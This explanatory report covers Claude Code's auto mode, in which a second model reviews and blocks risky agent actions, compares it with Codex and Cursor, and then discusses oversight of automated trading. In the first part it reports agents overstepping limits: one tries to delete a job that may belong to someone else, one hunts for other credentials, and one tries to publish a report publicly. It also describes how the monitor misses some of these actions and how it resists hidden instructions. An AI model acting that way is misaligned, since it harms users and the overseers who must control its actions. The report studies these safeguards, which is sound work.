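Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this rule "purposefully conservative" and says it stopped developers from starting a large task and walking away.

As described earlier, users with about 750 sessions let the agent run without any approvals roughly twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted it more. The automatic-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged roughly five a day or more. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, so growing trust probably explains only part of the difference.

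By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic also found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets commands run without approval. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. For another 43%, it covered any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

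OpenAI's staff had the same habit. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

For many developers, then, the alternative to an automated check wasn't a careful human reviewer but almost no check at all.

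### What the automated check examines

Anthropic calls its replacement auto mode. Under Anthropic's current published rules, Claude Code first applies the user's own settings, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a second model, which allows or blocks the action before it runs. Auto mode ignores permission rules as broad as the Python one because they would let the most dangerous commands skip this check.

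Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the checkout page on the shop's website. The agent can rewrite the page in her project folder without review, because she can restore the old version. If it then tries to publish the page to the live site, the check should block it unless she specifically asked it to publish.

In the original design, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model worked in two stages. A quick filter erred on the side of blocking, and the model then reasoned carefully only about the actions the filter had flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, but the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

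Anthropic designed the check to test whether the user authorised an action, as well as whether it looks dangerous. In one case from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other passwords it could use. Neither agent was under attack, but both went too far in trying to finish the task.

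By default, the check blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to who has access to a system, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. It also blocks Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted Grigorev's course platform. A user's general agreement to clean up duplicates shouldn't lift that block, but a message naming the exact deletion could.

The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the second model to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. This leaves the second model with less information. For example, if the agent tries to delete a job by its number, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

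### What happens after a block

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

A user can clear many blocks by describing the action precisely. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. The ban on sending code or passwords to outsiders is stricter, and to get past it the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

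After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If there is no one to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, and the agent continues with the rest of its work. The user's role is now close to level 4 on the scale described earlier, where the agent asks for her input only when it is stuck or needs her consent.

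### From preview to default

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview of auto mode on the Team plan |
| May | Auto mode available on the Pro plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week |

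Enterprise customers changed later than individuals and small teams. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, their sessions still started with manual approval in late September. Anthropic's release notes (2026) date their change to 28 September. The change applies when a person starts Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code and hasn't chosen another setting.

Administrators can still make manual approval the starting mode or remove auto mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start with manual approval unless they choose otherwise. The October change to the other Claude apps did not include Enterprise plans, and Anthropic promised to email those plans' administrators before changing their default.

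Unattended runs are more restricted. When a script starts Claude Code with no permission mode set, the current version denies any action that would need approval, unless the developer has arranged approval in advance.

### Does the check prevent more harm than manual approval?

In the trial with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, but the researchers had planted those commands. In flagged sessions from real projects, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was also less common with the check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

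However, some users choose manual approval because a mistake could do serious harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work in which one error could delete customers' data, so serious harm would be more common in them even if both methods caught the same share of errors.

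The percentages above cover only flagged sessions, so they also don't show which mode had a higher rate of harmful sessions overall. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. The percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automated ones, so the automated mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

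Anthropic might get a better answer by comparing how the rate of harm across all sessions changed on the plans that switched in August with how it changed on Enterprise plans, which switched six weeks later. This would avoid the problem of individual users choosing the safer mode for riskier work.

The check also misses some dangerous actions. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The 52 cases were actions that employees had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards, so people had caught at least some of the actions that the check missed.

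In later adversarial tests, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Both results come from deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often the check misses ordinary mistakes.

### How Codex and Cursor compare

OpenAI gives Codex a sandbox in which it can work without asking for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox usually covers the current project folder, and network access is off by default. Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. As of May 2026, the user answered these requests by default, but OpenAI also offered a second agent that could answer them.

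Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for each of the other 720, but the second agent approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

The second agent approved 99% of the requests it received, slightly more than Claude Code's users do. In OpenAI's tests, it missed about 10% of the cases where Codex had gone beyond the user's request.

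Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had made an automated check the default for new users by June 2026. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reviewer of riskier actions | Second model | User, as of May 2026 | Second model, for new users |
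| What can run without review | Reading files and most edits in the project folder | Actions allowed inside the sandbox | Many commands, through approved lists or a sandbox |
| What the second model can examine | User's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls | The action and the user's request, plus files in the project |

The last row shows a disagreement about how much the check should read. A command to run a program may be safe or dangerous depending on what the program contains, and Cursor's check can open the file to find out. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex's reviewer can also look up missing information, though it rarely does. A check that reads more can judge more accurately, but it gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. Anthropic found that a version of its check that received the agent's messages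 and the results of its tool calls was worse at spotting agents that exceeded their instructions.

### From approving commands to reviewing finished work

Programmers already had ways to catch mistakes before AI agents arrived. Automated tests run the code and report many of its faults. Version history records each change, so a developer can restore an earlier copy. An isolated environment keeps a faulty program away from customers. A developer can then submit her changes as a pull request, which colleagues review before the changes become part of the main program.

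These practices let a person review the result instead of each step. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m., with nobody awake to approve its commands. Nuro uses these overnight runs for tasks with a measurable goal, such as improving the driving software's test scores, so the agent can check whether each attempt helped.

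A finished change, like a plan, is also easier to judge than a single command, which may make little sense until the agent has run the rest.

The new arrangement works only if somebody reviews the result. Claude Code's check therefore blocks the agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no human has approved, or turning off the automated tests. In March it also blocked the agent from adding code directly to a project's main branch, the shared copy that everyone builds on, but Anthropic now allows this by default when the agent is working in that project. A team that wants a person to review every change has to protect the branch through its code-hosting service or add a rule that requires an approval prompt.

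Reviewing finished work also has weaknesses. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code, even though they had been responsible for each task from the start. There is also more work to review, since users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Colleagues who have to read them all could develop the same approval fatigue that developers had with commands, and each pull request is much longer than a command.

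Reviewing the result also can't undo what the agent did along the way. A pull request doesn't affect customers until someone merges it, but if an agent emails a customer or deletes live data, any harm happens before the review. The October extension to Anthropic's other apps is harder to justify than the change for code, because tasks such as sending a message have no version history to go back to.

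### Why some developers want stronger limits

When auto mode first appeared, Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI security, objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) to relying on a model for protection, because a model can give different answers to the same question. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Cursor's developers found this inconsistency in their own tests. Some versions of their check might allow an action six times and block the same action four times, usually because the instructions were too vague, so they rewrote the instructions.

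When Anthropic announced the new default in August, Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. The developer Rick Hightower (2026) went further in *Claude Code*, calling auto mode "a lot safer" than having a developer approve edits. But Willison pointed out that the check had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, and he wanted independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. A malicious software package, for example, could look like an ordinary part of a project but steal data once the agent runs it.

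Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did, lets one through about every 11,600 commands. A check that catches 89% lets one through about every 91,000. Even with the second check, a company whose agents run a million commands a month would let through about 11 dangerous ones. If the agents have no password for the live database, none of those commands can delete it.

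A sandbox also has drawbacks. Someone has to configure it for each new tool, and an agent has to leave it to use the internet or a live system. Fixed limits can be combined with an automated check. OpenAI's own staff must run Codex in a sandbox, with the second agent reviewing requests to go beyond it. Codex also needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites.

Anthropic advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. It also acknowledged, in its account of auto mode's original design, that the mode is "arguably" a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people review hundreds of routine commands that carefully, but doing so is more realistic for the handful that could take down a website.

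Some customers Vorwerck interviewed divide their work this way. The Gusto engineer returns to manual checks for Terraform and cloud infrastructure, as Grigorev did after losing the course platform. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health technology company Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but doesn't let it approve emails or chat messages to other people.

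## Why can people not approve trades one at a time in fast markets?

A manager who reads an email before an AI agent sends it loses a minute or two. In a fast share market, if a firm waited a quarter of a second for somebody to click "accept", its competitors would already have traded. So people approve a trading program and its limits in advance, and the program sends each order without further approval.

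### What a late answer costs

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share, called an order book. Each offer names a quantity and the worst price the sender will accept. Suppose the book for one company looks like this:

| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.03 dollars | 500 |
| Sell | 10.02 dollars | 1,000 |
| Buy | 10.00 dollars | 1,000 |
| Buy | 9.99 dollars | 700 |

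Someone who wants 200 shares immediately can buy them for $10.02 each. If several sellers offer the same price, the one who has waited longest sells first.

The two 1,000-share offers come from a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time so that other people can trade whenever they like. Its prices are called quotes. The midpoint between them, 10.01 dollars, is a rough measure of what the share is worth. The market maker earns one cent a share by selling at 10.02, or 10 dollars if it sells all 1,000.

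The same share also trades on a second exchange, where a large buyer suddenly pushes the price up to about 10.10. The market maker's offer to sell at 10.02 is now out of date, or "stale". Its software sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms' software sends orders to buy. The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If it processes a buy order before the cancellation, the market maker sells shares worth 10.10 for 10.02 and loses 80 dollars, as much as it earns from eight ordinary sales.

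Traders call this "sniping" or latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts a sniping opportunity whenever the midpoint rises more than a cent above the previous best selling price, or falls more than a cent below the previous best buying price. A price move in a different asset can also create an opportunity. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, give the example of a Chicago contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A big enough move in its price starts races around the world to trade every asset that usually moves with it.

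The market maker could try to cover its losses by charging more. Let *J* be the jump in the share's value, *q* the fraction of the firm's trades that hit a stale quote, and *h* the gap between its quotes and the midpoint, which is what it earns per share on an ordinary trade. It breaks even when

(1 − *q*) × *h* = *q* × (*J* − *h*)

which simplifies to *h* = *q* × *J*. The jump here is 9 cents, from 10.01 to 10.10. If one trade in ten hits a stale quote, the firm needs to earn 0.9 cents on each ordinary trade, so its one cent is just enough. Now suppose a person has to approve each cancellation, and half the firm's trades end up being with snipers. It would need 4.5 cents, so it would have to sell at about 10.06. Ordinary buyers would go to a rival offering 10.02, and the firm would be left with hardly any customers except snipers.

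As a compromise, a firm could let software cancel its old quotes and have a person approve the new ones. This would prevent most of the losses, but the firm would drop out of the market after every price change and then join the back of the queue at the new price. In a busy share, it might rarely have a quote in the order book.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

These races are hard to count because ordinary order-book records leave out failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, including the replies sent to firms that were too late. Aquilina and colleagues analysed about 2.2 billion of these messages, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

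The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer, with at least one trying to trade, at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond to the result. The permitted gap between messages therefore averaged about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500.

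Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest companies, averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have fallen within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day, so very few of the races can be coincidences.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, but the median gap was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

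For the average FTSE 100 share, a day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The top six firms won 82% of the races. Other firms posted 58% of the quotes taken in races but did only about 20% of the taking. Slower firms can therefore still post quotes, but they regularly lose money to the fastest firms.

The average race was worth only about 2 pounds, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about half a basis point (0.005%) on their other trades. On a 10,000-pound purchase, an investor paid roughly 3 pounds to trade immediately, and about 50 pence of that covered the losses from sniping. Ending the races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17%. Across the world's stock markets, the races would be worth around 5 billion dollars a year.

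The evidence that the races exist is much stronger than the evidence for how much they cost. When the researchers varied the permitted gap and the minimum number of participants, the estimated saving ranged from 7% to 42%, and the worldwide total from 2.3 to 8.4 billion dollars. For the worldwide total, they also assumed that sniping costs the same share of trading elsewhere as it did in London.

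*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) shows that orders also arrive within microseconds of each other at CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data do not include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

### Human reaction time

A person takes roughly 250 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a signal. That is 25,000 times longer than a 10-microsecond gap between the winner of a trading race and its rival. If that gap were stretched to one second, the person would take almost seven hours to respond. The 250 milliseconds covers only a reflex, and reading the order and deciding whether it makes sense would take several seconds.

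Even a computer can be too slow if its information arrives late. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that American firms with direct feeds from the exchanges see a new quote within tens of microseconds. In a sample from 2015 and 2016, the combined public feed took about 1,128 microseconds, but it has since become faster.

There are also too many orders for people to approve one at a time. The London data contain about 51 million messages a day, and each action by a trader produces at least two messages, one going in and one coming back, so traders take up to about 25 million actions a day. At five seconds per approval, this would require about 4,200 people working without a break for the whole trading day.

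A trader monitoring the program live can switch it off, but only after the order that worried her has reached the exchange. She is therefore on the loop for the program as a whole, but not for any single order.

### What people still decide

People at a trading firm choose the program's markets and strategy. They decide how much money it can risk, how large its orders and holdings can get, and what tests it has to pass before it goes live. They also decide when to switch it off. For example, the head of a trading desk might stop it for ten minutes around an interest-rate announcement.

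European rules follow the same division, in which people review the program and it decides on the orders. Guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that "autonomously determines one or more parameters of a trading order", according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Firms must be able to test each strategy and tell it apart from the others. The Dutch regulator, AFM, notes that firms must also assess their algorithms, trading controls and governance every year.

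The microsecond races happen in high-frequency trading, in which firms send and cancel huge numbers of orders. Much other automated trading is slower. For example, a pension fund's investment committee can spend a month discussing whether to buy two million shares in a company before it votes. If the committee approves, a trader chooses an execution algorithm, a program that divides the purchase into thousands of small orders and sends them out over a day or a week so that the fund's buying doesn't push up the price. Some of these orders may trade with a market maker's quotes, which a high-frequency program controls.

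A person approves the two million shares but not the small orders. Brokers once did this work by hand and could still do some of it, so automation here has more to do with cost and convenience than with reaction time. In a 2025 survey by the trade magazine The TRADE, about 63% of hedge-fund respondents used algorithms for more than half of their trading (Cocksedge, *Beyond the Data*).

### How much trading is automated?

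ESMA estimated that high-frequency trading made up between 24% and 43% of the value of share trading in a sample from nine EU countries in May 2013, depending on which trades were counted as high-frequency, as CMS (2014) reports. The estimate is too old to describe today's market, and it leaves out slower execution algorithms.

A count of all algorithmic trading would be higher. The EU's legal definition can apply even when a human intervenes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), so the pension fund's purchase would probably count even though a committee voted for it. In India, algorithms dominate every part of the market, including ordinary shares, according to National Stock Exchange data reported in Business Standard's *Trading with machine*.

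ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) reports that public order books open for continuous trading, where these races are possible, handled about 45% of the value of EU share trading in 2025, down from about 54% in 2022. They handled about 78% of trades by number. These figures do not measure automation, because people can send orders to a continuous market and algorithms also trade elsewhere.

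### Is this AI?

The programs that win races often need very little intelligence. A rule such as "cancel if the price on the other exchange rises by more than three cents" may be enough to decide when to cancel a stale quote. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that taking them is mainly a matter of speed. Some firms build their trading logic directly into hardware because ordinary software is too slow. A large language model would be much too slow, since it usually needs several milliseconds or more to produce a single word.

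Learned models are more useful when a better prediction is worth a slightly slower answer. According to AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), market makers use them to forecast short-term price movements and set their quotes. Brokers use them to choose an exchange for each order and decide how quickly to carry out a large purchase. A firm can also use a learned model to update the prices at which a simple, fast rule acts.

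ESMA (2026) also refers to the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading". AFM thinks the competitive advantage is moving from pure speed towards better models and more computing power. But it says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread and usually remains subject to human-designed approvals and governance. British financial firms were similarly cautious about agents in the 2026 survey described earlier, but they can still rely on trading algorithms whose orders nobody approves one at a time.

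Approval in advance is less reliable for a model that keeps learning than for a fixed rule. A model that a firm tests in January may behave differently by June, even if nobody has changed its code, so the people who approved it need to keep checking what it does.

### Could exchanges remove the need for speed?

Traders need to react in microseconds partly because of how exchanges work. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, call the race for speed "a symptom of flawed market design". An exchange that accepts orders at any instant and processes them one by one has to put one firm first, even if every firm receives the news at the same moment and has identical equipment. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for a slightly faster connection, and the opportunities to profit from being first don't disappear as equipment gets faster.

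Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer at 10.02 before the next auction. If it failed to, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards 10.10, so the market maker would get roughly what the shares were worth.

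Being 10 microseconds faster would help only if the news arrived within a specific 10-microsecond window before an auction. With auctions every 100,000 microseconds, that would happen about one time in 10,000. Firms would therefore have much less reason to spend money on speed and would compete on price instead. In a letter to the American derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that the market would be less prone to very brief crashes.

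Aquilina and colleagues favour reform, but they accept that the move from human to electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall. They also think the cost of sniping is too small to worry ordinary households saving for retirement. The case for batch auctions is strongest for large investors, for whom half a basis point adds up to a lot of money.

Europe already has something similar. ESMA found that frequent batch auctions grew from 3.1% of the value of EU share trading in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, reaching 7.9% in the last quarter of that year. But these auctions last only a few milliseconds and start when an order arrives or a possible match appears, not at regular intervals. Many also take their prices from the continuous market, so they couldn't simply replace it.

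Supporters told ESMA that the auctions reduce the race for speed and protect large orders from bad prices. Critics replied that they are not very transparent and do little to establish what a share is worth. The auctions' growth doesn't show which side is right, because traders may have other reasons to use them. For instance, the auctions often allow prices between the fixed steps used on ordinary order books, and some trading may have moved to them after the EU limited trading in "dark" markets, which don't display orders in advance.

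Even the full version of the proposal wouldn't bring back human approval, because a tenth of a second is less than half the time a person needs to press a button. A 2013 draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* suggested auctions every second, which would give a person time to press a button but hardly enough to decide on a trade. Exchanges already hold scheduled auctions, mostly at the end of the day, that last several minutes, so a trader can still read an order before it goes out. These auctions handled about 19% of the value of EU share trading in 2025.

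## What limits automated trading when no one approves each order?

In continuous trading, software checks orders because people don't have time to. A broker's computer can compare an order with a set of limits in microseconds and reject the order if it breaks any limit. The exchange applies its own limits and can pause trading in one share or across the whole market.

### An order's path to the exchange

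Pre-trade controls are limits that an order must pass before it reaches an exchange. The pension fund is buying two million shares at about 10 dollars each, and a fault could make its execution algorithm send an order for 500,000 shares instead of 500. If the broker allows at most 10,000 shares per order, its system will reject that order. A price limit, or "collar", would reject an offer to pay 100.20 dollars for a share that trades at 10.02.

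A limit on each order doesn't stop a program from repeating the same order. If the fault makes the program send the same 500-share order 10,000 times, the fund buys five million shares, even though every order is well within the limit. A credit or capital limit catches this because it applies to the orders' combined value. With a limit of 21 million dollars, the broker's system would stop the program after about 4,200 orders, when the fund had bought around 2.1 million shares. The total has to include orders still waiting to trade. Otherwise a fast program could send thousands more before the first purchases were counted.

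American brokers must have both kinds of limit under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker's controls must block orders outside suitable price or size limits, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total. The broker sets these limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule also covers customers who use their own software to trade through a broker's connection, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*.

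The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). It requires limits on price, order size and total risk, and adds a limit on messages so that a program stuck in a loop can't flood an exchange with new orders and cancellations. The system must also count how many times each trading strategy has run and, after a set number, switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, which approves another batch of trades rather than each one.

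If an order passes all these checks and still turns out to be a mistake, the firm needs a kill switch. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their waiting orders immediately, on every exchange they use. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and somebody usually has to realise something is wrong before using it. The European Commission therefore treats it as an emergency measure, alongside pre-trade limits, live alerts and checks after trading.

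### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges have to handle orders that are acceptable individually but together push prices too far. In the United States, the limit up-limit down plan sets a moving price band for each share. The band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes for most large companies, and 10% for most others, with wider bands near the close. If a large company's shares have averaged 10 dollars, they can't trade below 9.50 or above 10.50. If the lowest offer to sell drops to 9.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes.

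A separate rule halts the whole American stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID pandemic.

A 15-minute pause gives people on a trading desk time to find out why prices are falling, switch off a faulty program and decide whether to buy.

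European exchanges set their own thresholds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion to RTS 6, requires them to have pre-trade controls, ways to manage volatility, and rules on their members' kill switches.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Most of the American measures were introduced after 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a joint investigation by the SEC and the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, begins its account of the crash with one large sale.

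At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the value of shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500. The company's execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a 9% target means selling 900 in the next minute. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target doubles to 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived. The investigators found that high-frequency traders had done this, so the algorithm sold faster as real demand disappeared.

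By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Then an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could send and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Individual shares had no such pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent. A market-wide halt then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the SEC told Congress that the index had fallen only 9.16%.

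Economists still disagree about how much of this the fund's sale explains. CME pointed out that the sale was legitimate hedging and made up less than 9% of the volume during that time. The fund also kept selling for several minutes while the price recovered, which is hard to explain if its sale alone caused the fall.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour when prices collapsed. But they and the traditional market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. Others had to buy the rest, and few would do so except at much lower prices.

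In another paper titled *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling in another where the price is higher. Arbitrage normally spreads a large sale across many markets, but they found signs that it had broken down, which left the fund dependent on the few buyers in one place. They add in an INSEAD Knowledge article that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive, but the order of events supports their explanation.

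In 2015 American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders he meant to cancel. His orders are a weaker explanation, since the market conditions and the fund's sale can account for the data without them.

Which control would help depends on what caused the crash. If the sale was the main cause, a price limit in the fund's algorithm might have prevented it. If arbitrage failed, an ordinary sale on another bad day could start the next crash, and only a control covering many markets would help. The SEC and the exchanges mostly took the second approach. They first introduced pauses for individual shares, then replaced them with the price bands described above. They also lowered the market-wide threshold from 10% to 7%.

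### Knight Capital's leftover code

In 2010 the fund's algorithm followed its instructions. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its software made trades nobody intended.

Knight handled roughly a tenth of American share trading. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the feature afterward.

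SMARS ran on eight servers. A technician forgot to copy the update to one of them, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, orders with the reused setting started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

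Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large holding building up in one account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the holding came from. Their monitoring screen showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

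While the orders continued, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. People were supervising the system throughout, but their attempted fix made the problem worse for a while.

Knight had controls on orders coming in from customers, but those 212 orders were correct. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the ones that had entered it. Knight's price limit didn't apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. A tighter limit on order size wouldn't have helped either, since the average trade was about 100 shares.

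Knight had no control that stopped orders when its total position grew too large. The account where the shares piled up had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. In 45 minutes, Knight built up 6.65 billion dollars of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales, or about 2.5 million dollars a second. At that average rate, even a firm-wide limit of 100 million dollars would have stopped SMARS in about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about 7 million dollars instead of 460 million.

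This is why a limit on total exposure can work even when people can't approve each order. No one has to work out which of 4 million trades is wrong, or why. People set the limit in advance, when they have time to think, and the software only has to add up the exposure and compare it with the limit.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight had reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it satisfied the rule. Its reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS failed. Less than a year before the 2012 failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had fixed only that problem. After the failure, it paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to let an independent consultant review its software process and its limits. The counter that RTS 6 now requires on each strategy is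 meant to stop the same kind of runaway program.

### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a person at Citigroup in London approved a trade twice, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's two main financial regulators.

A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the order form's box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

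The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of 58 million dollars. Other fields showed the true value.

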